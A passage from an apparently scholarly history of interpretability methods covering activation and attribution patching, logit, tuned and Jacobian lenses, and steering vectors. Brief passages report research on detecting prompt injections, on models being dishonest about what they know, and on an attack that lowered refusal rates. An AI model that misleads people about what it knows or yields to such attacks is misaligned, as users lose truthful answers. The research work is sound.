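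According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed activation patching to Meng and colleagues. The guide classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the fact-editing method from the same paper. In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe instead credit activation patching to the 2020 papers by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger's group. They also observe that popular guides and tutorials often begin their accounts of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on one would have no reason to look for earlier work.

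The 2020 study was not hard to find. The paper by Meng and colleagues that the guide references cites it, as does a paper on which Wang and colleagues thanked Nanda for feedback. The mistake looks like a teaching shortcut, in which a technique is credited to the paper most readers know it from. Nanda did not repeat it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), written with Fred Zhang, which credits Vig and colleagues.

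Vaidyanathan and colleagues now cite both 2020–2021 lines of work for activation patching. Their co-author Aaron Mueller also worked on the 2021 agreement study, so we can't tell from their paper how widely other mechanistic researchers know this history. At least for patching, the leading papers kept the link to mediation analysis, but the guide dropped it. The link to interchange interventions was already weak in those papers.

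### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a separate run for each component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, which means 1,200 runs for every pair of prompts, and there are far more neurons than heads. In 2023 Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, that estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is a component's activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ the measure of the output, then

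$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M(a) \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation begins to move, and the estimate assumes that this rate stays constant all the way to $a'$.

The score that Michel and colleagues used in 2019 to rank attention heads for pruning is almost a special case of attribution patching. Removing a head replaces its output with zero, so $a' - a$ becomes $-a$ and the estimate becomes $-a \cdot \nabla_a M$. With the loss as $M$, this is the product in their formula, apart from the sign, which they discarded before averaging over examples. Attribution patching applies the same approximation to activation patching, an existing experiment that inserts the value from another prompt instead of zero. It keeps the sign, so it can distinguish heads that help from heads that hurt.

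The estimate fails when the output curves. If $M(a) = a^2$ and the activation moves from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is only 2 × 2 = 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example the new term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exact.

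Earlier corrections were based on curvature in the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

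For large swaps, they split the move from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and correct each one. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. To save computing time, they propose a reliability score that compares the correction with the original estimate and flags doubtful components, so that researchers need to fix only those. But computing the score already requires the one-step correction, so flagging saves time only if researchers reserve the slower multi-step version for the flagged components.

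Zhang and Wang compare their method with other gradient-based techniques, but their related work section doesn't mention the pruning score. They also treat activation patching as the standard that a good approximation should match. But even an approximation that matches activation patching exactly can mislead, as the simplest case of redundancy shows.

### Two components that each seem useless

Suppose two components, A and B, each have the value 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Either is enough to produce the right answer, so the output is

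$$y = A + B - AB$$

| A | B | Output | Which run this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Clean with A corrupted, or corrupted with B restored |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Clean with B corrupted, or corrupted with A restored |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted |

In the clean run, patching A or B alone changes nothing, but patching both destroys the answer. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the answer depends on them. In the corrupted run, restoring either component recovers the whole answer, so each appears to matter.

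Attribution patching doesn't help. At the clean values, the gradient with respect to A is 1 − B = 0, and the second derivative with respect to A alone is also 0. The estimate of zero is exact, but the joint effect appears only in the mixed second derivative with respect to A and B. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out because the number of calculations needed to measure them for every pair of components grows with the square of the number of components.

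If the model instead needs both components, so that $y = AB$, the effects of corrupting and restoring are reversed. Corrupting either component ruins the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. Component A may therefore hold the relevant information and still not change the output until B is restored too, so the rule of thumb in *PatchLens* that an unchanged output means the information was elsewhere can fail.

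Wang and colleagues used a similar example to explain why they tested their circuit for completeness. If a model has two identical circuits in parallel, finding just one of them is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

### Interactions in the name circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the general form of the problem. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

$$I = Y(c, c) - Y(r, c) - Y(c, r) + Y(r, r)$$

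For the redundant pair, $I$ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which cancels a denoising effect of 1. For the pair that must work together, $I$ = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the denoising effect is zero. A negative interaction means the component has a smaller effect when the rest of the model is working normally.

They measured this in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, using the same prompts with three unrelated names as the corrupted input. One name mover, a head that copies the right name to the output, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, changing the difference between the two names' logits by 2.58. Its noising effect was 0.29, which ranked 12th. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

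Denoising alone would miss other heads. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that "John" appears twice. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads gives later heads little useful information.

The backup heads turned out to be of two kinds. Removing the name movers hardly changed the effect of three of the four backup heads that resemble them, so those three are not backups in the ordinary sense. Another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Only removing groups of heads together reveals this difference.

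Replacing the outputs of more heads can lower the logit difference less. Replacing those of the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it toward the wrong name once the circuit was disabled.

Noising and denoising rank the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (correlation 0.92) when the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. The closer agreement doesn't make swapped names a better choice, because the swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so the four induction heads fall outside the top 26 in both rankings.

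Benchmarks can miss the problem of interaction between components. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from known algorithms, because the correct circuit is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such models from one benchmark and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the hidden state, so the effects of different components mostly add up. A method that does well on these models may still fail on a trained one. The most common realistic benchmark, the name circuit, comes from patching experiments itself, so its list of heads isn't an independent standard for judging other methods.

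Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring the interaction rather than subtracting it, because a large value is a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt or on other components. This fits the evidence from the name circuit, where each direction of patching missed a different group of heads. Researchers who measure the interaction still need to test combinations of components, and the number of combinations doubles with each added component.

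### Calls to state the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should say under what conditions their patching results would support a causal claim. They borrow the practice from economics, where authors usually state such conditions before they interpret an estimate. For activation patching they list three:

- The components under study account for all the causal paths.
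- Patching doesn't switch on a parallel circuit that is normally dormant.
- The output measure reflects the property of interest.

Backup heads can violate the first two. A measure such as the difference between two logits can violate the third because it ignores every other word the model might predict.

Lin and Liu's favourite example of a hidden assumption is a patch that replaces only part of a hidden state. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as expected even when the model doesn't normally use the patched direction. The result looks like a successful localisation but comes from a pathway that the patch activated. This is a serious objection to treating any change in output as proof of a mechanism.

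Their evidence on how researchers write is weaker. They read ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed some of them in passing. They report the same absence in another 30 papers, but the two coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details of those, which can't show whether the body of a paper contains such a section. The coders agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57% of cases.

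Lin and Liu are also too harsh on the name circuit. They list no test that could have proved the causal claim wrong, but Wang and colleagues ran one when they searched for failures of completeness, and their circuit failed it.

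## 2020 to 2026: Learned decoders for the middle layers

Kao and colleagues' method and the logit lens both apply a model's own output layer, unchanged, to its middle layers. This fails when a middle layer stores information in a different form from the last layer. From 2020, researchers tried to solve this by fitting a separate decoder to each layer. Fitted decoders can extract more information, but the answer may come from the decoder rather than the layer, which was already a worry about probes.

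### A new output head for every layer of BERT

In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) asked whether BERT's middle layers contain facts that its last layer lacks. Earlier studies had tested BERT's factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is ___", but only at the last layer. Wallat and colleagues wanted to run the same test at all 12 layers of BERT-base, but considered BERT's own output head unsuitable because it had learned to decode masked words only from last-layer states.

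They therefore froze BERT and trained a new head for each layer. Each head transforms the 768 numbers of a hidden state and then scores about 30,000 vocabulary entries, using about 24 million weights. Together, the 12 heads have more than twice as many weights as BERT. The heads were trained on BERT's own training task, predicting masked words, using Wikipedia passages.

The largest test had 34,017 sentences about 41 relations, such as which city is a country's capital. The last layer missed 18% of the facts that at least one layer's head got right. On the three other tests, it missed about a third. For "Rocky Balboa was born in ___", the head at layer 10 ranked "Philadelphia" first, but the last layer ranked it 26th.

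Overall accuracy rose from layer to layer, fastest after layer 8, and only 7% of relations in the largest test peaked before the last layer. Some "forgotten" facts may also be lucky guesses by one of the heads, because the count gives BERT 12 chances at each fact. The loss of facts was larger in a model fine-tuned to answer questions, where 43% of relations peaked in a middle layer. This fits the common finding that fine-tuning changes the last layers most.

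### Decoding weights

Other NLP researchers applied the unembedding to a model's weights. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each of its neurons:

$$f = \sum_k m_k v_k$$

Here $m_k$ measures how active neuron $k$ is, and $v_k$ is what the neuron adds to the hidden state when active. Multiplying $v_k$ by the unembedding shows which words the neuron promotes and requires no input text. The top words often form recognisable groups, such as prepositions or countries. Mor Geva and colleagues applied this method to feed-forward layers in papers from 2020 to 2022, and Guy Dar and colleagues extended it to other weight matrices in 2022. Like the logit lens, the method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

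### Why the logit lens fails on some models

Belrose and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no plausible predictions before layer 21. In 2021, nostalgebraist had noticed the problem with GPT-Neo and tried to fix it by including the model's last layer in the decoder, which only partly helped.

Even when its output made sense, the lens favoured some tokens more than the model's final predictions did. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, and did the same for the model's final predictions. They compared the two averages using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. The final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only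 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

Such a bias makes it risky to interpret changes from layer to layer as a model gradually settling on a prediction. If the lens gives a common word too low a probability in every middle layer, that probability will rise in later layers regardless of the text. Part of the apparent change in the model's prediction is then due to the lens's error disappearing.

Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. First, what the later layers add to the hidden state may be far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. Second, the way the hidden state encodes information drifts with depth. They compared which dimensions of the hidden state vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns differed more the further apart two layers were.

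### The tuned lens

Each cause suggests its own correction. A constant vector $b_l$ can stand in for what the later layers add on average, and a matrix $A_l$ can translate the layer's encoding into that of the last layer. Together they give the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \text{LN}(A_l h^l + b_l)\, W_U$$

The formula still uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding $W_U$. If $A_l$ is the identity matrix and $b_l$ is zero, it reduces to the logit lens.

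The toy model from the account of the logit lens can show both corrections. Its hidden state at "cabinet" went from (2, 1), which favoured "is", to (2, 3), which favoured "are". Now suppose that the middle layer stores its two numbers in reverse order, as (1, 2), and that the later layers add (0, 2) on average across all texts. The tuned lens would then compute

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

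which matches the model's final state exactly. But the middle layer still leaned toward "is". The lens got "are" from what later layers usually add, before the model had worked it out for this sentence.

To find $A_l$ and $b_l$, Belrose and colleagues minimised the average difference between the lens's output and the model's final prediction $p$ at the same position:

$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h^l)\big)\right]$$

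They chose this target instead of the actual next word so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything about language that the model had not learned. Training the lenses for a whole model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new unembedding for each layer, which is close to what Wallat and colleagues had done. It needed much more training than the matrices and often predicted worse. For the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding has 80 million weights, while each matrix has 2.56 million.

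Belrose et al. judged the tuned lens mainly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a predictor is choosing between. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family they tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and it was much less biased. A lens trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

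"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. It finds the directions whose removal changes the lens's output most, then removes each one from the model's hidden states. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens correlated strongly with its effect on the model (0.89), and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens reads features the model uses, but not that the model has already reached the lens's answer by that layer.

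They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. A detector based on how the lens's predictions changed across layers was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler detector, which checked whether one middle layer's hidden state was unusual, did just as well on those five and did worse on only one of the other four.

### Linear shortcuts

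At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a very similar decoder. They used linear regression to predict the last layer's hidden state from an earlier one:

$$\min_{A}\ \sum_s \big\lVert A\, h_s^{l} - h_s^{L} \big\rVert^2$$

The sum is over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. The model's own output layer then takes $A h^l$ as input. The same method works between any two layers. Regression takes much less computation than the gradient descent used for the tuned lens.

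On the largest GPT-2, the shortcut's top token matched the model's final choice more often than the logit lens's did, by more than 20 percentage points at nearly every layer up to the 44th of 48. On masked words in BERT-large, the shortcut gave the model's final prediction more than a quarter of the time from the third layer on, while BERT's unmodified output head almost never gave it in the first ten of 24 layers.

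That baseline follows the procedure of Kao and colleagues, except that they left every word visible. The result suggests that their success in the early layers depended on the output head recovering a word already in the input.

For the sentence "Aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", the unmodified head at layer 12 ranked "cyclist" first, followed by "emergencies" and "seniors". With the shortcut, the top five words were all years between 2006 and 2010. These were dates, as the sentence required, although BERT's final answer was a month, "September".

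Yom Din and colleagues also used the shortcut to speed up a 24-layer GPT-2, letting it stop early when its prediction was confident. While still matching the full model's top prediction 95% of the time, it skipped an average of 3.3 layers with the shortcut, compared with 1.4 without.

### What the decoder may supply itself

| | Wallat and colleagues | Belrose and colleagues | Yom Din and colleagues |
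|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted for each layer | A complete output head | A square matrix and a constant vector | A square matrix |
| Weights per layer for a model the size of BERT-base | About 24 million | About 0.6 million | About 0.6 million |
| Target | The masked word in real text | The model's final probabilities | The model's final hidden state |
| Main risk | Learning from the text what the model doesn't know | Anticipating what later layers will compute | Anticipating what later layers will compute |

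The heads in the first column are the most exposed to the problem that Hewitt and Liang raised with their control tasks, because they are large and their training rewards correct predictions regardless of how the heads produce them. If the hidden state at the blank identifies Rocky Balboa, a head could in principle learn the link to Philadelphia from Wikipedia instead of reading it from the hidden state.

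The 2023 methods avoid this because they train the decoder to match the model's output, so predicting better than the model doesn't improve the decoder's training score. But if the information in a layer usually leads to a certain answer, the decoder can learn to output that answer before the model has computed it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that this happens in practice when they trained a tuned lens on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the lens's matrices had almost no effect, and nearly all of its difference from the logit lens came from the constant vectors. These vectors are the same for every input, so the lens's advantage in those layers can't have come from reading the hidden state better.

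In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip intermediate steps. One prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The logit lens output was unreadable in the earlier layers, but later showed "Mars" and then "red".

### Who cited whom in 2023

Belrose et al. and Yom Din et al. each describe the other's work as simultaneous with their own. Neither paper cites Kao et al. or Wallat et al. Belrose et al. cite the logit lens blog post and Alain and Bengio's probes for the idea of decoding each layer separately. They also compare their method with model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching for vision models in 2015.

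Yom Din and colleagues, writing from the NLP side, didn't cite the blog post, although "logitlens" is one of their paper's keywords. They credited Geva and colleagues and other NLP researchers with the practice of applying the output layer to middle layers. Omissions went in both directions, as a paper from the mechanistic side didn't cite the two BERT studies.

The tuned lens is an openly acknowledged extension of the logit lens. It overlaps less with *BERTnesia*, which fits a different component to a different target. Still, Wallat and colleagues had recognised more than two years earlier that BERT's output head was unsuitable for middle layers, and had trained a replacement for each layer.

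### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a decoder that needs no training. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For every layer, they averaged the Jacobians from the hidden state at one position to the final hidden states at that position and all later ones:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{L}}{\partial h_t^{l}}\right] \qquad \text{JLens}(h^l) = \text{LN}(J_l h^l)\, W_U$$

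The average covers 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens can show words that the model might output later rather than next.

An invented example shows how this differs from regression. Let $x$ be a number in the hidden state at one position and $z$ a number at an earlier position, and suppose the final output is

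$$y = x + 2z$$

If $x$ and $z$ are usually equal in ordinary text, regression on $x$ alone gives $y = 3x$, because the coefficient on $x$ also includes the effect of $z$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is 1, the actual effect of $x$. A regression decoder therefore captures what usually accompanies a state, while the Jacobian measures the effect of a small change to the state.

### How different is it from regression?

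Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the two are closer than they look. They use a result by the statistician Charles Stein. If $h$ follows a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then for any reasonably smooth function $f$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope that linear regression would find. For $y = x^3$, if $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, both the average derivative and the regression slope are 3. But if $x$ is always either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3 while the slope is 1.

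*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) objects that hidden states are far from normally distributed, since a few of their values are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this creates an error and give a formula for it. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, the error was largest in the early layers, which may help explain why the lens works poorly there.

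The regression used by Yom Din and colleagues and the Jacobian lens would generally differ even if every hidden state were normally distributed. First, Stein's result treats the output as a function of one hidden state, but a transformer's output also depends on the states at other positions, like $z$ in the example above. Second, the regression predicts only the final state at the same position, while the Jacobian lens also includes final states at later positions.

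Ostrow and colleagues offer another account of what the average picks out. For a direction $v$ of length one, they split the strength of its averaged effect into three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect of a small change along $v$ on the last layer, $\rho_\tau$ is how similar that effect is at different later positions, and $\rho_c$ is how similar it is in different texts. Effects that point in opposite directions in different texts cancel out. The lens therefore favours information that the model uses the same way almost everywhere, such as a document's topic, and can miss information whose use depends on the context.

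### The claim about a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues concluded from experiments that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can report, control and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. They compare this to global workspace theory in neuroscience, according to which people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic released the paper in July 2026 with a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*.

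In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" direction in the hidden states with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split each concept's vector into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance. Replacing it with the same part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder.

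This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the method selects directions by their effect on the words a model produces. The arithmetic experiments are better evidence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, although the first two appear in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked this without the lens by adding differences between average hidden states. Changing 21 to another number altered the answer only at layers around 71% of the way through the model, and changing 42 only at layers around 79%.

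They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens found that step most often on all six, though it beat the logit lens only narrowly on two. The tuned lens came last. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, however, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large commercial models, and they don't know whether small ones have a similar workspace.

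Anthropic also published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), including Neel Nanda. The experiments on multi-step reasoning convinced Nanda that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he considers the lens only a rough way to read it. One alternative explanation is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so swapping the country also partly swaps its capital. In Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked much better than swapping the answer at the same layers, which is evidence against this explanation. But in a reproduction with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

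### Averaged Jacobians before the lens

Evan Hernandez and colleagues had already averaged Jacobians in 2023 to study how language models recall facts. For a relation $r$, such as which instrument a musician plays, they approximated the model's computation as

$$o \approx W_r s + b_r$$

where $s$ is the hidden state for the subject, "Miles Davis", and $o$ is the one from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix $W_r$ is the average Jacobian of $o$ with respect to $s$ over a handful of examples of the same relation.

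The Jacobian lens applies the same operation more broadly. Hernandez and colleagues needed a new matrix for every relation, and each matrix turned a subject into one kind of answer. Gurnee and colleagues average over ordinary text, so they use one matrix per layer for every topic, and the result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Ostrow and colleagues' analysis suggests that this broader average would weaken an effect that is consistent within one relation but not across different texts, while an average within that relation would preserve it.

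The Jacobian lens extends known methods, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the 2023 work when introducing the lens and again when discussing related research, where they write that their construction follows the same principle. They also credit the logit lens for the idea of decoding middle layers and the tuned lens for using a separate linear map for each layer.

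## 2022 to 2026: Directions return as steering vectors and features

The lenses decode hidden states without changing them. From 2022, other researchers added directions to the hidden states while a model generated text, to change a whole sentence or answer. Giulianelli and colleagues had moved hidden states along a probe's direction in 2018, but only to correct a verb. The newer methods have names such as steering vectors, activation engineering and representation engineering. Most compute their directions in ways NLP researchers already knew.

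### One vector for each sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether a single vector could make GPT-2 write a sentence of their choice. They left the model's weights alone, started from a random vector $z$ and used gradient descent to find

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

where $x_t$ is token $t$ of the target sentence. To generate the sentence, they gave the model only a start token and added $\hat{z}$ to its hidden states. They called $\hat{z}$ a steering vector.

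They tried this on 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, using the smallest GPT-2. When they added the vector in the sixth or seventh of the 12 layers, the model reproduced nearly every sentence exactly. The BLEU score, which measures the match with the target, was 100 in those layers, 34 at the word embeddings and 7 just before the unembedding. The low score before the unembedding makes sense, because a fixed vector added there makes the same words more likely at every position, and no later layer can turn it into a sequence.

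Recovery was worse for sentences with shuffled words and worst for random tokens, so the vector doesn't simply store the sentence, and the method depends on what GPT-2 learned about language in training. Each vector represents a particular string of words, not a concept.

A concept direction appeared in the next experiment. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, found a steering vector for each, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a multiple of the result to the steering vector of a new sentence:

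$$z' = z + \lambda\,(\bar{z}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{z}_{\text{negative}})$$

With $\lambda$ at 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". Changing positive sentences to negative was less reliable. At the same strength, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about a bitter taste, and only at 2.0 did it become "the taste is unpleasant." The method did about as well as an earlier system built for this task, but methods borrowed from machine translation did much better. The paper calls the procedure unsupervised, although it needs sentences labelled by sentiment.

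### A vector from two prompts

Finding a vector by gradient descent takes many runs of the model. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) needed only two. They called their method Activation Addition and had first described it in forum posts.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the desired property, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
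2. Run the model on each prompt and save the hidden states $h_+$ and $h_-$ that enter a chosen layer.
3. Subtract one from the other and multiply by a strength $c$.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result to the hidden states at the first few positions, and let the model continue.

For the prompt "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues picked the most striking of three outputs for such examples, but they also ran systematic tests. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of continuations with wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

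Effects were smaller on harder tasks. A later revision of the paper includes results for Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta. Steering lowered the model's average toxicity score only from 0.114 to 0.108 on prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. It raised the success rate for continuing negative film reviews in a positive tone from 41.7% to 66.9%, the best result in the comparison. For continuing positive reviews in a negative tone, the rate rose from 13.8% to 26.8%, while competing methods on other models reached more than 50%. Steered text was also less fluent.

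Turner and colleagues say that adding numbers at a roughly chosen place inside a transformer works because models represent features as directions. The same change to an ordinary program's memory would normally break it. The additions that Merullo and colleagues found inside GPT-2 Medium are related evidence. Besides capital cities, they tested two changes of word form. The vector for capitalising a word made the right form the model's top prediction in 53.5% of cases, but the vector for past tenses did so in only 7.8%.

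### Representation engineering

Two months after Turner's paper, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) proposed a research area built on such vectors. The paper divided the area into reading, which finds a concept's direction, and control, which uses that direction to change the model's behaviour. It contrasted this approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upwards.

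"Representation Engineering" (2023) introduced linear artificial tomography, a method named after brain scans, to read concepts such as honesty from a model's hidden states. The model receives the same text with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. The method takes the difference between the hidden states in each pair and applies principal component analysis to the differences. The first component is the "reading vector" $v$, and its dot product with a token's hidden state, $h \cdot v$, measures how honest the model is being at that token. Between five and 128 examples are usually enough to find the vector.

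One test compared three ways of choosing answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Average accuracy across three sizes of Llama 2 was 32.3% when the researchers took the answer the model gave the highest probability, and 47.2% when they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. Taking the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction gave between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the direction.

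Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often know the truth and are dishonest about it. This is a strong conclusion to draw from the numbers, because more than half of the gain came from asking the models about truthfulness. The low starting score may therefore partly reflect how the standard test picks an answer.

The simplest way to control the model is to add the direction $v$ to its hidden states or subtract it. Another is to remove the hidden states' component along $v$. A stronger variant computes a new vector for each input by running the model on that input under two opposite prompts. Because this is slow, another method trains small additions to the weights that reproduce the effect permanently.

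The most careful experiment tested memorised text. Llama 2 completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. The researchers computed a direction from the openings of famous and invented books, and subtracting it lowered the completion rate to 37.9%. Subtracting a vector with the same numbers in random order lowered the rate only to 87.4%, so the larger drop was not just the result of disturbing the model. The model could still date historical events almost as well as before (96.2%, down from 97.2%).

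In another experiment, an automated attack reduced a model's refusal rate for harmful requests to 16%. Strengthening the model's response to harmful instructions raised the refusal rate to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

### The same direction from all three methods

The invented two-number states from earlier show how closely these calculations are related. The plural states were (3, 5) and (5, 5), and the singular states were (0, 2) and (2, 0). Subtracting the singular average from the plural average gave (3, 4).

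Subramani and colleagues compute their sentiment offset as this same difference of means, but use optimised vectors instead of ordinary hidden states. Turner and colleagues use one example from each class, so their result depends on which two examples they choose.

| Plural minus singular | Difference | Angle from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) − (0, 2) | (3, 3) | 8° |
| (5, 5) − (0, 2) | (5, 3) | 22° |
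| (3, 5) − (2, 0) | (1, 5) | 26° |
| (5, 5) − (2, 0) | (3, 5) | 6° |

The four differences average to (3, 4), so a single pair gives a noisy estimate of the difference of means, as a single word pair did for the gender direction in 2016.

Computing the reading vector takes one more step. Suppose we use the pairs in the first and last rows, whose differences are (3, 3) and (3, 5). Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, here (3, 4), which leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1). The first component would then be the vertical axis, along which the two differences vary, and the direction they share would be lost.

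Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every second difference. The inputs become (3, 3) and (−3, −5), with an average of (0, −1). Subtracting it leaves (3, 4) and (−3, −4), so the first component lies along (3, 4). With two pairs, the result always matches the difference of means, and with more pairs it is usually close. But the component could equally point along (3, 4) or (−3, −4), so the method needs a few labelled examples to establish which direction means "plural".

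Bolukbasi and colleagues had also applied principal component analysis to the differences within pairs of words like "she" and "he", so the reading vector transfers their 2016 method to hidden states. Removing the component along $v$ is the same operation they applied to "nurse", apart from the rescaling, and amounts to one round of iterative nullspace projection.

These papers mostly add new ways to use the direction. Because a hidden state depends on the whole text, researchers can now define a concept with an instruction instead of a list of words. The effects extend over whole answers, and the concepts include behaviours such as lying or reciting a memorised text. Of the four outcomes set out at the start, this is a known method extended.

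Turner and colleagues also argue that successful steering is better evidence that a model uses a direction than a probe is. The argument is sound, but Giulianelli and colleagues had already made it when they changed a language model's activations to correct its verb agreement. It is also weaker when the vector comes from a single pair of prompts, because the vector then includes every difference between the prompts, not only the intended one.

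### Directions for truth

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and trained a linear probe to give each a probability of being true. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two probabilities, the probe minimises

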